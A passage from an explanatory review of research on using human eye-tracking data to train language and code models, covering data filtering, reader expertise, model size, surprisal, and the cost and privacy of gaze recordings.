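| Version | Examples | Descriptions: no gaze → gaze | Change | Names: no gaze → gaze | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings | 10,676 | 49.30 → 50.67 | +2.78% | 96.90 → 99.61 | +2.80% |
| Filtered | 7,949 | 40.02 → 42.01 | +4.97% | 92.78 → 96.09 | +3.56% |
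| Strict | 4,991 | 24.41 → 24.36 | −0.21% | 82.92 → 95.68 | +15.38% |

For descriptions, moderate filtering increased the benefit of gaze and strict filtering removed it. But strict filtering also halved the score of the network without gaze, which the quality of the gaze data can't affect. The smaller dataset had made the task much harder, and a network that has barely learned to write descriptions may be unable to use good gaze data. Training on 4,991 examples drawn at random from all the readings would separate the effect of better readers from the effect of less data.

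For names, strict filtering had the opposite effect and produced the largest gain under mild noise. This could be because good readers provide better data, or because *EyeTrans* used the eye jumps to recognise copies of the same recording. That shortcut would still work when the ordinary transformer had too few examples to learn from. Under heavy noise, the gain was only 2.8 points with strict filtering, compared with 11.8 with moderate filtering.

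### Native speakers, learners and experts

Readers of prose differ in how well they know the language. Brandl and Hollenstein (2022), in *Every word counts*, examined recordings of native speakers of 13 languages, who read texts in their own language and, in most cases, in English too. They calculated each person's share of reading time per word and correlated it with attention in the first layer of three multilingual models. These are the results for the English texts:

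| Model | Native English speakers | Learners, by native language |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.26 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| XLM-R | 0.35 | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| mT5 | 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.13 |

Learners' gaze matched the models better than native speakers' gaze did. Among all readers of the English texts, those with higher vocabulary scores matched mBERT less well (correlation −0.42). Brandl and Hollenstein attribute this to word skipping. Skilled readers skip many words, while slow, careful readers look at most of the sentence, much as first-layer attention spreads over most of it. The closer match may only mean that both learners and the first layer are less selective, so it doesn't make learners' gaze better training data.

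Most researchers average over readers, which hides such differences. Brandl and Hollenstein acknowledge some evidence that averaging gives more robust results, presumably because it also removes noise. But the average can describe a reading pattern that no individual followed. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) uses recordings of 52 native and 56 non-native speakers reading science articles, and represents each reading of a sentence as a table that counts the eye's jumps from every word to every other. The table for a ten-word sentence has 100 cells, and a reader who makes a dozen jumps fills at most 12 of them. Averaging over 52 people fills many more, and the result no longer shows which jumps belonged to the same reading.

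The information lost by averaging gaze data across readers matters most when a system is meant for a particular kind of reader. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) uses a gaze model to influence the stories a language model writes, then tracks the eyes of native and non-native speakers as they read them. Reading times averaged over both groups would be a poor guide to what either group finds easy to read.

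For code, it is still unclear whether experts' gaze is more useful than novices'. *EyeTrans*, *EyeLayer* and EyeMulator all use gaze data from the same 27 students (average age 23.8). The students had passed a Java test, but that is not enough to support the EyeMulator study's references to "expert" reading. Bansal and colleagues used recordings of professionals and gained about 1 per cent, but their method differs too much from the others for a fair comparison.

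### Do larger models gain less?

*EyeLayer*, which adds a small gaze-predicting module to a language model, reports results for five models. It concludes that smaller models gain more, perhaps because larger ones have already learned good attention patterns. The table gives BLEU-4 scores and the gains on two other measures:

| Model and parameters | BLEU-4 without module | BLEU-4 with module | Gain | ROUGE-L gain | METEOR gain |
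|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 14.35 | 15.39 | +1.04 | +1.54 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.31 | 16.18 | +1.87 | +1.39 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.36 | 15.12 | +1.76 | +5.28 | +5.43 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.64 | 16.86 | +1.22 | +0.68 | +1.21 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 15.24 | 17.22 | +1.98 | +1.57 | +1.86 |

The two Llama models fit this conclusion. The Qwen models fit it on ROUGE-L and METEOR but not on BLEU-4, where the larger one gained slightly more. CodeBERT, by far the smallest model, had the smallest BLEU-4 gain, though its architecture is different. With five models and one score for each, these results don't establish a trend in either direction.

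A developer could also use a larger model instead of adding gaze. Llama with one billion parameters and the gaze module scores higher than the three-billion version without it on BLEU-4 (16.18 to 15.64), but lower on ROUGE-L (23.51 to 24.57) and METEOR (29.33 to 29.83). If the gain from the module is real, it is nearly as large as the gain from tripling the model's size. EyeMulator's results show no clear effect of size between one and three billion parameters. StarCoder and Llama both have about one billion, but StarCoder gained 25.5 points in completion, while Llama gained 3.2.

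Larger models can still show large gains from gaze when their baselines are weak. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of paired answers. Adding predicted gaze raised the accuracy of Mistral (7 billion parameters) from 41.2 to 60.5 per cent, and that of two versions of Llama 3 (8 billion) from 46.9 to 58.4 and from 50.9 to 58.5. Two of the three baselines were below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute the low baselines to small models and little training data. Mistral's relative gain of 47 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much gaze would improve a competent reward model.

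### Better language models are worse at predicting reading times

Research on reading suggests another way that model size could matter. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared five sizes of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT, two families of language models. The better a model predicted the next word, the worse its surprisal predicted how long people spent on each word. Surprisal from the larger models underestimated reading times for names and overestimated them for function words such as "might" and "and". Oh and Schuler suspect that large models memorise sequences from their training text, and so assign low surprisal to names that slow human readers down.

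Model size and training data usually grow together, so Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied them separately. Most models of the sizes used today matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then diverged from human expectations. Oh attributes this divergence mainly to the amount of training data, although very small models can't capture human expectations well either. Current models train on trillions of tokens, far more than two billion.

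These studies measure a model's next-word predictions, not its attention, so they don't show that gaze stops helping as models grow. Large models may even have more to learn from people because they differ more from them, though part of that difference comes from training on more text than any person reads. When Kiegeland and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to fit human reading times more closely, its next-word predictions got worse.

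### How large a model has anyone tried?

The largest language models trained with gaze appear to have 8 billion parameters. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reached that size in 2024, and Lee and colleagues' reward models were no larger in November 2026. ScanCoder's largest code model and Sarch and colleagues' image model also have 8 billion. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, about 50 times as many, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes. Zhang and colleagues say limited computing power kept EyeMulator to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

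Some larger models have been given gaze data as input. Sarch and colleagues gave people's fixations to a model with 122 billion parameters, which wrote training examples for the smaller one. *GazeSummary* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a record of what one person looked at and has it write a summary for that person. The record is either a heatmap laid over the text or a list of the sentences that held the reader's gaze. Adding gaze to the input doesn't require training the model, so it can be done with a model of any size, but it doesn't test whether gaze can improve the model itself.

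### What recordings cost, and what they reveal

Zhang and colleagues paid each student in the *EyeTrans* study $60 to read 24 or 25 methods in a session of roughly 50 minutes, so each reading cost about $2.45 and took about two minutes. At that rate, recording one person on each of the 16,492 methods in *EyeLayer*'s summarisation data would take 560 hours and cost about $40,000 in payments. Four readers per method, as in *EyeTrans*, would take about 2,200 hours and cost about $160,000, excluding equipment and staff. A large AI company could afford this, but a university laboratory might struggle to. Sessions must also be in person with a calibrated eye-tracker, and strict filtering would roughly double the price of each usable reading.

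Gaze recordings contain information about the reader. *Eye-tracking-while-reading* describes eye movements as highly idiosyncratic and reports growing use of machine learning to predict readers' characteristics from them. Brandl and Hollenstein cite a 2017 study in which Berzak and colleagues identified people's native language from their eye movements while reading English. Their own correlation of −0.42 with vocabulary scores shows that gaze also carries some information about language skill, though too little to judge one person confidently.

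Removing names may not be enough to make eye-tracking data anonymous. If eye movements are distinctive, someone with a second recording of the same person might be able to match the two. Zhang and colleagues also warn that employers could use gaze analysis to monitor programmers. For EyeMulator, they released only statistics combined across readers, such as how often people looked at a loop. Averaging over readers protects the people recorded, but it also discards much of what makes gaze informative.
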